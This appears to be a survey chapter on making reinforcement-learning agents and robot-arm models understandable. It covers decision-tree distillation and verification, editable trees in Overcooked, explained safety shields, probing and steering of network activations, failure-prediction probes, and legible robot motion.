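Clips and graphs help people guess the rule behind an agent's behaviour, but designers can also give the agent a rule that people can read, most often a decision tree. At each step the program starts at the top of the tree, answers yes-or-no questions about the current state, such as whether a pole is leaning left, and takes the action at the end of the branch. If the tree controls the agent, the branch is a faithful explanation of the action because it produced the action, but if a network stays in control, the tree is only a surrogate for the network.

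### Distilling a network into a tree

Trees are hard to train by trial and error. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an earlier method that refits a tree throughout reinforcement learning. After 200,000 practice runs it scored only 104 of a possible 200 points at balancing a pole on a cart. Their own algorithm, VIPER, starts from a trained network and distils it, which means training a tree to reproduce the network's choices:

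1. Run the network, and record the states it meets and the action it takes in each.
2. Draw a training set from these records, picking states where a mistake would be costly more often, and fit a tree to it.
3. Run the tree. For every state it reaches, record the action the network would have taken there, and add this to the earlier records.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and finally keep the tree that performs best in tests.

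Step 3 matters because a good network rarely lets the pole come close to falling, so records of its own runs contain few examples of how to recover. A slightly inaccurate tree will soon need those examples.

The weight of a state in step 2 is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where V(s) is the return the network expects if it carries on as usual. For a network that always takes its highest-valued action, this is the same number that HIGHLIGHTS uses to pick clips. The warehouse robot's states would have a weight of 1 on the empty floor and 30 beside a worker, so VIPER would be 30 times as likely to draw the second state. If a network has no Q-values, VIPER uses the logarithms of its action probabilities instead.

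Bastani and colleagues use an artificial example to show why counting mistakes is not enough. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. The network goes left and, just before the end, turns into a side passage that leads to a prize, while a slightly smaller prize lies at the right-hand end. A policy that always goes left matches the network in every state but one, yet it misses the passage and wins nothing. Always going right wins nearly as much as the network does, even though it differs from the network almost everywhere. VIPER's weight is a rougher measure of the reward lost through a mistake, because it assumes the worst available mistake regardless of which one the tree would make.

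The weighting still seems to help. DAGGER, the older algorithm on which VIPER builds, treats all mistakes alike. It needed a tree with 7,967 nodes, counting questions and final actions, to get a perfect score of 21 on the Atari game *Pong*, while VIPER needed 769. VIPER scored 20 with 127 nodes, so gaining the last point took a tree about six times as large.

*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) argues that VIPER's trees fall short of the best possible trade-off between size and performance. *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out a more basic limit, which is that the distilled policy performs poorly when the tree approximates the network poorly.

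### Proving what a tree will do

Bastani and colleagues wanted trees mainly because a computer can check them. A tree divides all possible states into regions and assigns one action to each region. If researchers have equations for how the environment responds, they can write a claim such as "the agent never loses" as a set of linear inequalities. A program called a solver then searches for a state that breaks the claim. If none exists, the claim holds for every state the equations cover, including states never reached in testing.

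They did this for a simplified *Pong* with one paddle and a wall. In their set-up, the ball needs at most 40 steps to come down from the upper half of the screen and return. If the ball always returns within 40 steps, the agent never loses.

VIPER produced a 31-node tree for this game that played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a case near the edge of the screen in which the paddle wavered and could miss the ball. Bastani and colleagues traced this to a poor action in one region and added a rule at the top of the tree to override it. A second check took less than five seconds and found no further failures. The original network did not fail in the case the solver had found, so distillation had apparently introduced the fault. However, the researchers had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults.

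Such a proof is only as reliable as the equations it uses. For the cart and pole, Bastani and colleagues used a linear approximation and covered only the first ten steps. They had no equations for Atari *Pong*, so they checked a weaker property, which was how far the readings could change before the action did. The check took just under three seconds per state for the tree. A tool for checking networks took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and timed out after an hour on the fifth. To prove that a warehouse robot never hits anyone, engineers would need a model of how people move.

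### Trees that a partner can edit

A readable policy may also be easier to change. In *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024) illustrate why people might need to change a policy, using one of the *Overcooked* agents that Carroll and colleagues trained with a model of human play. In Coordination Ring, a person tried to pass ingredients across the middle counter, which saves both players walking. The agent froze for about 80 per cent of the remaining game, and the team scored nothing. When the person instead walked round the ring as the agent did, the team scored 40.

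Paleja and colleagues therefore built agents whose trees their human partners could edit. They trained the trees directly by reinforcement learning, without first training a network to copy. An ordinary yes-or-no question is awkward for this, because a tiny change to its threshold usually changes nothing and then suddenly flips the answer. During training, each question therefore has a smooth version:

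y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w·x − b)))

Here x is the list of features, w their weights, b the threshold and α the steepness of the change from no to yes. The learning algorithm uses this smooth version to calculate its adjustments, but the agent acts on a hard yes-or-no test of a single feature.

Larger trees learned better, so the researchers started with trees of 256 leaves, the end points that determine the action. They then deleted branches that no state could reach, for example because the answer to an earlier question already determined the answer to a later one. This pruning left two leaves in one kitchen and three in the other, and did not change the agents' behaviour. Each leaf holds probabilities for the possible actions, because trees with one fixed action per leaf performed worse.

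The trees are this small partly because they use only 13 yes-or-no features, such as what each player is holding, and choose whole tasks, such as fetching an onion. A separate route planner works out the individual moves.

### How the readable partners performed

Fifty people aged 18 to 32, most of them engineering students, played with one of five kinds of partner, ten people to each:

| Partner | What happened between rounds |
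|---|---|
| Editable tree | The participant saw the tree and could change its questions, actions and probabilities, up to 16 leaves |
| Self-adjusting tree | The program retrained the tree for five minutes on the participant's play, then showed it |
| Visible tree | The participant saw the tree, which stayed the same |
| Hidden tree | The participant saw nothing of the same unchanging tree |
| Opaque network | The participant saw nothing of an unchanging neural network |

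Everyone played four rounds in each of two kitchens, Forced Coordination and Optional Collaboration, and tried to score as much as possible in the last round. In Optional Collaboration, players could work alone, but a soup of mixed ingredients earned 50 points and a plain one earned 30, which rewarded passing ingredients across the counter.

The network started ahead of the tree. In simulations with the partners used in training, it averaged 403 to the tree's 315 in Forced Coordination, and 295 to the tree's 171 in Optional Collaboration.

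The network kept much of this advantage with people. In Forced Coordination, it did significantly better than every kind of tree when judged by each person's best round, with p-values from below 0.05 against the hidden tree to below 0.001 against the editable one. But several people with editable trees beat the network group's best score in the third and fourth rounds. In Optional Collaboration, the network beat the self-adjusting, visible and hidden trees (p < 0.001 for each), but its lead over the editable tree was not significant. The editable tree also did better there than the visible and hidden ones (p < 0.05 for each), though in the final round alone its only significant advantage was over the visible tree.

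Seeing the tree without being able to change it brought no measurable benefit in either kitchen, although an earlier *Minecraft* experiment had found that tree displays improved people's situation awareness. With ten people per group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants may also have learned as much about a two-leaf policy by playing with it as by seeing the tree. And understanding a weak partner accurately helps only if the person can work around its weaknesses or correct them.

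Practice led to significant improvement only in the Optional Collaboration kitchen, and only with the editable and self-adjusting trees (p < 0.01 for each). People who already knew about decision trees improved more there. They were not the only group surveyed in that kitchen, where people overall rated teamwork with the editable tree as more fluent than with the self-adjusting or hidden tree. Their ratings of the editable tree and the network did not differ significantly. Ratings of the editing interface averaged 58 (standard deviation 28), and ranged from good to very poor.

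The trees and the network differed in training as well as readability. The researchers trained each tree alongside a single partner, but trained the network by fictitious co-play with 96 partners of varying skill. Some of the network's advantage may therefore come from its more varied practice. Comparing the visible and hidden trees isolates the effect of seeing the policy, but no comparison in the study isolates the effect of using a tree instead of a network.

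### Other sources of readable rules

*Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write a policy as two trees. The first tree predicts what the partner will do, and the second uses that prediction to choose the agent's next task. GPT-4o turns both trees into ordinary program code, which plays *Overcooked* with a simulated partner. GPT-4o then reads a record of the game, identifies a branch that hurt performance and proposes a fix. The new version replaces the old one only if it scores at least as well.

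In one run, the first version of the policy fetched a dish as soon as a soup was ready, even if another pot needed onions. A repair made it fetch the dish only when the pots were full. With this and two other repairs, the average score rose from 160 to 186.7.

Once the tree is finished, the agent no longer needs the language model. It made decisions 97.1 per cent faster than two agents that query a model during play, and the whole process took 77.7 per cent fewer queries.

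Zhang and colleagues also report rewards 35.4 per cent above the average of eight other methods, some of them weak. The tree came first in eight of ten combinations of kitchen and player position, beating the best alternative by between 4 and 9 per cent. In one position in Forced Coordination it scored 35.6, compared with 61.3 for the best alternative, apparently because it had learned one partner's habits for passing objects. A study with 20 volunteers compared the full method only with two reduced versions of itself and did not test whether anyone understood the trees.

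*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues, 2026) uses logical rules instead of a tree. Inductive logic programming searches for the shortest set of rules that fits a list of examples, here the recorded states and actions of trained agents. For a simulated warehouse robot, one rule is that a robot carrying nothing moves forward if a shelf due for delivery is at most one cell to the north. The rules are a surrogate for the network, which still controls the robot.

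The rules seem sensible but account for little of the robot's behaviour. Veronese and colleagues measured how often the rules implied the action the robot took, and the share rose from about 8 per cent early in training to almost 30 per cent at the end. These figures may overstate the match, because the measure doesn't penalise rules for also implying actions the robot did not take. A rule to move forward in every situation would score 100 per cent for that action. The rules for loading a shelf matched the robot's actions much better than those for moving, so a reader could rely on them more.

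Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, a small student project, change the features. A tree normally asks about one quantity at a time, so it needs many questions to capture how a pole's angle and speed work together. They combine the two into a measure they call pole urgency:

urgency = θ + K × θ̇

where θ is the pole's angle, θ̇ its angular speed and K a constant. With K = 0.5, a pole that leans by 0.1 radians but is swinging back at 0.2 radians per second has an urgency of 0.1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0, so this measure gives no reason to push.

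With this feature, a tree at most seven questions deep kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 test runs, as the original network did. But the network applied smooth forces, while the tree kept switching abruptly between pushing left and right. On a real machine this could cause severe wear, which the score would not show.

### Explaining a safety shield

A shield checks an agent's possible actions at every step and blocks those it classes as too dangerous, leaving the network to choose freely among the rest. People could therefore learn from a readable shield what an agent will not do, even if nobody can read how it chooses among the permitted actions. But a shield is often a huge table of states and permitted actions. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) turns such tables into small trees.

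They start from a model of the environment and a safety rule, such as "never collide". The risk of action a in state s over the next h steps is

risk(s, a, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × risk(s′, h − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and risk(s′, h − 1) assumes that the agent takes the safest available actions from then on. The shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds a chosen limit. If every action exceeds it, the shield permits only the least risky.

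The explanation has three levels. Suppose a car is at position 3, an obstacle is at position 7, and someone asks why the car is not allowed to keep its speed.

- **How risky is the situation?** The first tree classes it as critical, meaning that some actions are safe and others are not, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
- **Which actions are allowed?** The second tree permits only braking, because the obstacle is less than 5 metres away.
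- **What would the blocked action lead to?** A third diagram shows the car moving to position 5, after which even braking would end in a collision within two steps.

The size of the trees depended heavily on the task:

| Simulated task | Entries in the shield's table | Nodes in one full tree | Nodes in first-level tree | Average nodes in second-level tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane road, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
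| Three-lane road, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three-lane road, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Aircraft taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |

Splitting the explanation into levels helped most on the hardest task, where a reader needs to read about 100 nodes to understand one situation instead of 555. On the three-lane road with fixed speed, a single tree would work just as well. The first-level trees classify every state in the model correctly, so they do not have the fidelity problem of Veronese and colleagues' rules. This guarantee still depends on the model, and Rieder and colleagues have not yet tested the explanations on users.

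### Does readability cost performance?

The reported scores suggest that it often does, but that the cost varies widely:

| Task | Size of tree | Tree's score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole (Bastani and colleagues) | 3 nodes | 200 | 200 |
| Atari *Pong* (Bastani and colleagues) | 769 nodes | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot (Bastani and colleagues) | 9,757 nodes | 4,014 | 4,189 |
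| Forced Coordination (Paleja and colleagues) | 2 leaves | 315 | 403 |
| Optional Collaboration (Paleja and colleagues) | 3 leaves | 171 | 295 |

A decision tree can balance a pole with a single question. The running robot's tree lost 4 per cent of its score even with nearly 10,000 nodes, while the tiny *Overcooked* trees lost 22 and 42 per cent.

Much of the loss in *Overcooked* may arise because good rules are hard to find. Paleja and colleagues also hand-wrote a simple program in which two agents share ingredients, and the pair scored 408 in Optional Collaboration, well above both the tree and the network. Explicit rules can therefore work well in that kitchen, but training didn't produce rules that good.

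Zhang and colleagues' tree outscored networks trained by fictitious co-play, the method behind Paleja and colleagues' opaque partner, in all ten combinations of kitchen and position. This comparison is also confounded, because a hand-built program helped the tree by turning its chosen tasks into moves. Still, the result is further evidence against assuming that readability brings a fixed loss of performance, at least in a small game whose state, like the data in most of Rudin's examples, comes as meaningful features.

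### When a tree is hard to read

A 769-node tree in which every question has two answers contains 385 leaves, each with its own rule. Bastani and colleagues limited their *Pong* trees to at most 16 questions on any branch, so someone could trace the reasons for one move in a minute or two. Hardly anyone could keep all 385 rules in mind and predict how the agent would play. The tree can therefore explain single moves, and a solver can check it, but it gives a person a poor global explanation of the agent. The running robot's tree, with almost 4,900 leaves, gives an even worse one.

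Short rules can also be hard to understand. One input to the *Pong* tree is the paddle's jerk, the rate at which its acceleration changes, which few players could judge by eye. One of Veronese and colleagues' rules has the robot load a shelf at distance zero to both the east and the south, which presumably means the robot is underneath it. Zhang and colleagues' program uses plain terms, but in its first version one rule sends an empty-handed agent for an onion if a pot has room, and another sends it for a dish if a soup is ready. Both conditions can be true at once, so the reader must also know which rule the program checks first.

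A readable policy needs clear input features, and something has to supply them. Bastani and colleagues gave their *Pong* tree the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle, although the original network worked from images. A warehouse robot would need another component, probably a neural network, to find people in its camera images. Even if the robot's tree had a clear rule to stop when a person is within two metres, the robot could still hit someone the network failed to detect.

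## Reading the network inside the agent

When a neural network controls an agent, researchers with access to it can study its activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next. Unlike the weights, which stay fixed after training, activations change from moment to moment, so they may contain information about what the agent has detected and what it is about to do. Researchers mainly use linear probes, which predict a concept such as "a person is near" from the activations, and interventions, in which they change the activations to see whether the agent's behaviour changes too.

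### Probes and interventions

To build a probe for a warehouse robot, researchers could record its activations at thousands of moments, label each moment "person" or "clear", and learn a list of weights for each label. The score of label k is

l_k = w_k · g

where g is the list of activations and w_k the weights for that label. The dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The probe predicts the label with the highest score. Say there are only two activations, g = (0.5, 2), and the weights are (1, −1) for "person" and (−1, 1) for "clear". The scores are −1.5 and 1.5, so the probe predicts a clear aisle.

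One common intervention adds the probe's weights for a label to the activations. For example, adding the "person" weights (1, −1) to the activations (0.5, 2) gives (1.5, 1), for which the probe predicts a person. If the robot then slows down in an empty aisle, these activations probably influence its speed. Researchers also try random changes of the same size, because any large disturbance might slow a robot down.

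A probe alone can't establish this influence. The probe may be computing the concept from raw information, so a careful study also trains a probe on the agent's input for comparison. Even if the network has computed the concept, its later layers may not use it. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) gives an example with π0.5, a model that moves robot arms according to camera images and written instructions. Probes on the model's late layers identified the type of instruction with over 99 per cent accuracy, but when the researchers told the simulated robot not to do a task, it did the task in 29 of 30 runs.

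### Redirecting a maze-solving network

In an early study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They searched its activations for a goal by eye instead of training a probe, then tested what they found with interventions. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner. When it was somewhere else, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point where the two routes split, predicted which it would do in 82.4 per cent of mazes, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing "cheese".

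A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers looked at these grids and found eleven channels with high values where the cheese was. They replaced the activations in those channels with ones from a different maze. The agent's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in that maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

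Setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the agent to the matching part of the maze, as if the cheese were there. This tests a supposed goal more directly than a policy graph can, because the researchers can move the goal inside the network and see whether the agent follows.

Their control was only partial. The agent was harder to steer to places far from its usual route to the top right corner, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all eleven channels, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. Mini and colleagues also calculated the difference between the activations with and without cheese in the maze. Subtracting this difference made the agent much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect.

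### Plans inside a Sokoban agent

Finding a goal in the network doesn't show how the agent will pursue it. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8-by-8 grid. Because the player can't pull boxes, one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent had no built-in model of the game for trying out moves in advance, but it might still have learned to plan rather than just acquiring a large set of good reflexes.

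Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. They began by probing for two concepts at every square:

- **Agent approach direction:** from which side the agent will next step onto this square, if it ever does.
- **Box push direction:** which way the agent will next push a box off this square, if it ever does.

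Each concept can take five values: the four directions and "never". The network has 32 activations per layer for each square, so a probe needs only 160 weights. The researchers trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others. The probes did far better than ones trained on the board itself, which suggests that the network had already computed most of what they predicted. The predictions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

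As the agent computed, these paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In some games a path first followed a short, impossible route, then switched to a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, which gave it 15 extra rounds of computation, the arrows predicted more accurately what it later did.

For the interventions, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. At every step, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route. They also added the weights for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route, until the agent had made that move. An intervention succeeded if the agent solved the level by the long route. In one set of 200 levels, the agent itself had to take the long route, and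 in another it had to push a box along it.

| Layer changed | Agent's detour, probe weights | Agent's detour, random weights | Box's detour, probe weights | Box's detour, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The arrows also changed after an intervention, so the agent seems to have followed a different plan rather than merely strayed from its original one. Versions of the agent saved during training began to benefit reliably from extra waiting time only once the probes could read their plans well.

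Bush and colleagues conclude that the agent plans. There is strong evidence that it represents its future moves and that these representations influence what it does. The evidence that it evaluates plans is weaker, because it comes mostly from examples of abandoned routes, and a network might repair a bad route without comparing the consequences of two routes. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second type of network and in a small version of *Pac-Man*, but they leave open whether agents generally learn to plan.

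A person playing alongside this agent could use the arrows whether or not they amount to planning in the full sense. The arrows show the agent's intended route on the current board before it sets off, while a policy graph gives the probability of its next move based on past games. But the concepts are unusually easy to choose in Sokoban, because the board has 64 squares and the network keeps a separate set of activations for each, whereas a warehouse floor has no such squares.

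### Steering robot arms

π0.5 belongs to a family of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movement. Developers start with a model trained on images and text, then train it to imitate recorded robot movements. Some of these models, including π0.5, have a separate part called the action expert that generates the movement. Much of the research uses LIBERO, a collection of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate.

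Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, looked for units in the network associated with words such as "fast" and "slow", and fixed their activations at a chosen value. In LIBERO, the arm moved about 28 per cent further on average with the "fast" units turned up than with the "slow" ones turned up. On a physical arm, changing the "low" units made the arm carry a toy penguin along the lowest path, but changing the "high" units had little effect. The "slow" and "fast" units showed the same pattern, but in that test the arm carried out only the model's normal actions, and the researchers calculated what the altered model would have done. Adding the words to the instruction had less effect than changing the units.

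With a probe for a number, such as the height of the gripper, an intervention can be more precise. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, calculate the smallest change u that brings the probe's reading back to a limit:

u = (limit − reading) × w / ‖w‖²

where w is the list of probe weights and ‖w‖² the sum of their squares. With w = (3, 4), a reading of 30 cm and a limit of 25 cm, u = −5 × (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.6, −0.8). Adding this to the activations changes the reading by 3 × (−0.6) + 4 × (−0.8) = −5, exactly as required. The formula guarantees only the reading, not what the arm does. In LIBERO and on a physical arm, though, π0.5 kept to such limits better with the corrections and still performed its tasks, with about 1 per cent more computing time.

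These methods require researchers to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a large set of features, each a direction in the space of activations, and rebuilds the activations at any moment from a few of them:

activations ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

Here uᵢ is the direction of feature i, αᵢ is how strongly it is active, and b is a constant. Training penalises both reconstruction error and the sum of the αᵢ, so most features are off most of the time. Ideally, each feature then corresponds to one thing a person could name.

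An autoencoder can reproduce most of the variation in an agent's activations and still lose information the agent needs to do its task. Grant and colleagues trained one on π0.5's activations, averaged over the 50 positions that represent its upcoming actions. The reconstruction accounted for more than 95 per cent of the variation, but when they put it back into the model, the model's success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent.

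### Features that hold on new tasks

Many features may also be too narrow to help in a new place. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) reports features for movements and meanings, but also features tied to particular training episodes. Further training on small datasets increased this memorisation. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) reports that at most one feature in ten was general, and fewer than one in 200 in the model OpenVLA. The paper attributes this result partly to the method.

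Ahmed and colleagues analysed each position in the network separately instead of averaging, and accepted a name for a feature only if its precision was at least 0.9 on new recordings and its recall also passed a minimum. Suppose a feature is active at 100 moments, and the gripper is about to close at 93 of them. Its precision for "gripper closing next" is 0.93. If the gripper is about to close at 300 moments in all, the feature's recall is 93/300, or 0.31. In OpenVLA, some names were still accurate on a task that the researchers had kept out of the analysis, though it came from the same group of LIBERO tasks as the others.

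The researchers then fixed individual features at a high value. In OpenVLA, this raised the share of steps in the named direction from at most 25 per cent to at least 92 per cent for 12 of 14 features named after movements. In π0.5, turning up a feature that accompanied movement in one direction had the opposite effect, reducing such movement from 36 to 6 per cent of steps, while turning up random features left it at 48 per cent. The feature would still be useful for predicting the arm's movement, but an engineer who turned it up to produce that movement would make it less frequent.

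Grant and colleagues studied what the action expert represents just before the arm moves. They recorded π0.5's activations during one task and copied them into the action expert while the robot faced another scene and instruction. Excluding near-ties, the simulated robot's movements were closer to the recorded task than to the requested one 99.6 per cent of the time, compared with 52.1 per cent for the model SmolVLA and 57.0 per cent for GR00T N1.5. On a physical arm, the copied activations made π0.5 do the recorded task in 26 of 26 runs for one pair of tasks and 18 of 26 with the tasks reversed. Random changes of the same size did this in 1 of 48 runs. When the researchers moved the object by 10 to 15 cm, the arm reached for the object's old position in all 50 runs.

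They argue that this explains why such models often fail when someone moves an object slightly. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion. The copied activations come from the end of the action expert, so copying them is close to replaying the recorded movements. Without them, the physical arm did go to the moved object. The result does show that these late activations encode positions in the workspace. A person standing in the workspace might find a position more useful than the object's name, because it indicates where the arm is heading.

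### Warnings before a failure

*SAFE* (2025) compared a robot model's activations during successful and failed runs and found that activations from failures on different tasks fell in the same region, a "failure zone". In one run, the activations entered this region when the robot dropped a pot. An alarm at that point would come too late to prevent the failure.

Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, therefore trained a probe only on the part of each failed run before the failure. The probe is a small neural network rather than a linear one, and it uses the history of the run. The researchers used Google's Gemini model to mark when each failure began in the videos. The table shows the share of failures the probe had detected by that moment, averaged over permitted false-alarm rates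 from 0 to 40 per cent. Raising alarms at random at the start of runs would score 20 per cent.

| Test | Tasks seen in training | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 in LIBERO | 75.1% | 47.9% |
| LIBERO-X, a harder simulation, with a whole type of skill left out of training | 67.8% | 39.0% |
| Physical robot | 47.6% | 25.8% |

The probe was better than most competing methods on new tasks, but on a physical robot doing a new task, its warnings were little better than chance. It is fast enough to use while a robot is working. In LIBERO-X, the probe took 0.12 milliseconds on a graphics processor, and the robot chose new actions only every 400 milliseconds.

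Users can also set limits on false alarms and missed failures, and the method certifies no threshold if the data can't support both. This happened in 4 to 7 of 14 trials, depending on the limits. When the method did certify a threshold, both limits held on familiar tasks, but on new tasks the false-alarm limit held in only 40 to 86 per cent of trials.

Even a probe that met its limits could raise mostly false alarms if failures were rare. Suppose a robot fails in 5 of every 100 runs, and its probe catches 60 per cent of failures early but wrongly flags 10 per cent of successes. Over 100 runs, the probe will raise on average 3 correct alarms and 9.5 false ones. People working beside the robot might soon ignore the alarms.

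Ahmed and colleagues use named features to explain the alarm. If the gripper closes short of a bowl, an observer can't tell whether the robot misjudged the bowl's position or closed too early. If the feature for "gripper closing next" is on while "gripper near bowl" is off, their system reports an early decision to close. This reading is plausible, but an inactive feature doesn't prove that the network lacks the information. On the physical robot, linear probes found every concept the researchers looked for, including those without a named feature.

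In simulation, the system caught 99 per cent of π0.5's failures and raised false alarms in 3 per cent of successful runs, but it typically raised the alarm 10 steps after the failure had begun. On a physical arm, the main version was not reliably better than chance. Another version, chosen in advance, caught 8 of 11 failures in a task with a pot and a lid, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm. The operator usually stopped it about two seconds after something went wrong, so these alarms came at roughly the moment of failure.

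A language model turned the feature records into written diagnoses. It identified the right type of failure in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases and 3 of 8 cases on the physical arm. For OpenVLA, 85 to 89 per cent of its answers about details such as grasping matched the records, so the wrong diagnoses came mainly from records that lacked the concepts needed to tell failures apart.

The most serious gap for bystanders is that neither warning system tracked danger to them. Ahmed and colleagues' concepts describe the gripper, the objects and the stage of the task, and both teams defined failure by the task. A run in which the arm put the bowl on the plate but hit someone's hand on the way could count as a success. To close this gap, engineers would have to record robots working near people, find features that track a person's position, and test whether the robot's movements depend on those features.

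They would also need access to the model. *ActProbe* (2026) points out that closed models don't allow this, and argues that internal features transfer poorly to new tasks because they mix the appearance of a scene with the robot's behaviour. Its own detector uses only the model's output actions. In Podolinsky and colleagues' simulated tests, however, that detector gave fewer early warnings on new tasks than their internal probe did, so an outside safety inspector without access to the model would have to accept a less effective detector.

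## Communicating intent during joint work

A person working beside a robot arm can watch the arm, listen to a spoken message or glance at a screen while doing their own part of the job, but they can't inspect the robot's network activations and have no time to study a policy graph. An explanation given during the work takes attention away from the job, so it has to be worth the interruption.

### Legible motion

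A robot can sometimes communicate its intent through its movement, since people nearby have to watch the arm anyway. Suppose two cups stand side by side, and a robot's hand starts in front of the midpoint between them. Someone who knows that the robot is fetching the right-hand cup expects the hand to go straight there. Someone who doesn't know would find out sooner if the hand first swung out to the right. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call the straight path predictable, because people expect it once they know the goal, and the swinging path legible, because it reveals the goal early.

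Their model assumes that people expect a robot to be efficient, which means keeping some cost C low. The most predictable path is therefore the cheapest one. Legibility depends on what an observer can infer while the hand is still moving. If it has gone from its start S to a point Q, the observer's probability for goal G is

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(G) × exp(−[C(S→Q) + C*(Q→G) − C*(S→G)])

Here P(G) is the probability the observer assigned to G beforehand, and C* is the cost of the lowest-cost path between two points. The expression in square brackets is the extra cost of reaching G through Q instead of directly. The larger this extra cost, the less likely the robot is to be heading for G.

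For the two cups, let the cost be the path's length in centimetres, and let both cups seem equally likely at first. When the hand has moved 10 cm forward, the figures are as follows:

| Path | Hand's position | Detour if going to the right cup | Detour if going to the left cup | Probability of the right cup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 2.5 cm right of centre | 0 cm | 1.6 cm | 83% |
| Swinging out | 6 cm right of centre | 0.7 cm | 4.4 cm | 98% |

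The legibility of a whole path is the average of this probability over the movement, with more weight on the early part:

legibility = ∫ P(G | path up to t) (T − t) dt / ∫ (T − t) dt

where T is the time the whole movement takes. Checking the hand only at a quarter, a half and three-quarters of the way gives weights of 3, 2 and 1. On the straight path the probabilities are 83, 99 and almost 100 per cent, for a score of 0.91. The swinging path scores about 0.99.

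By this formula alone, a wider swing is always better, because it makes the left cup even less likely. But people can imagine goals other than the two in the formula, so a hand that veers far to the right may seem to be heading for something else, or to be faulty. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how far the path may depart from what an observer would expect. In its studies with novices, exaggeration made the motion more legible up to that limit, but beyond it people found the path confusing and became less confident that they knew the robot's intent.

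How easily a person can read a robot's intent from its motion also depends on where they are. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa, in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, note that earlier algorithms assumed the observer could always see the robot's whole configuration. A person sitting at the right-hand end of the table sees a swing to the right as movement towards them, which is harder to judge than movement across their view.

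Legible motion can help people work with a robot, in addition to helping them guess its goal. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) found that, in a physical collaboration task, predictable and legible motion improved performance and made the work more fluent, and that people's ratings of trust and comfort rose. The thesis also extends the method to deception, since the same mathematics can pick a path that suggests the wrong goal.

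The method needs a definite goal and a list of alternatives. A conventional motion planner starts with a goal, but a trained policy may contain no separate record of one. Developers could reward a policy for legible paths during training, though this would change the agent's behaviour rather than explain the behaviour it already had.

### Correcting a person's model of the robot

A bystander can see from a robot's motion which cup it is reaching for, but not why it folds its arm before driving off. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Fetch, a mobile robot with an arm. Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso before it moves, or it may topple over. To move a block, it picks up the block, tucks its arm, drives to the new place and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the balance problem expects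 the same plan without the tuck, so the tuck looks like wasted effort.

Chakraborti and colleagues treat an explanation as a correction to the person's model of the robot. The robot's plan π is already the cheapest in its own model. An explanation is complete if it changes the person's model into a new model M such that

cost of π in M = cost of the cheapest plan in M

If plans are compared by number of steps, the robot's plan has four and the plan the person expects has three. Once the person learns that the robot can move only with its arm tucked, the three-step plan no longer works. The robot's plan is then as short as any that does, so it needs no further explanation.

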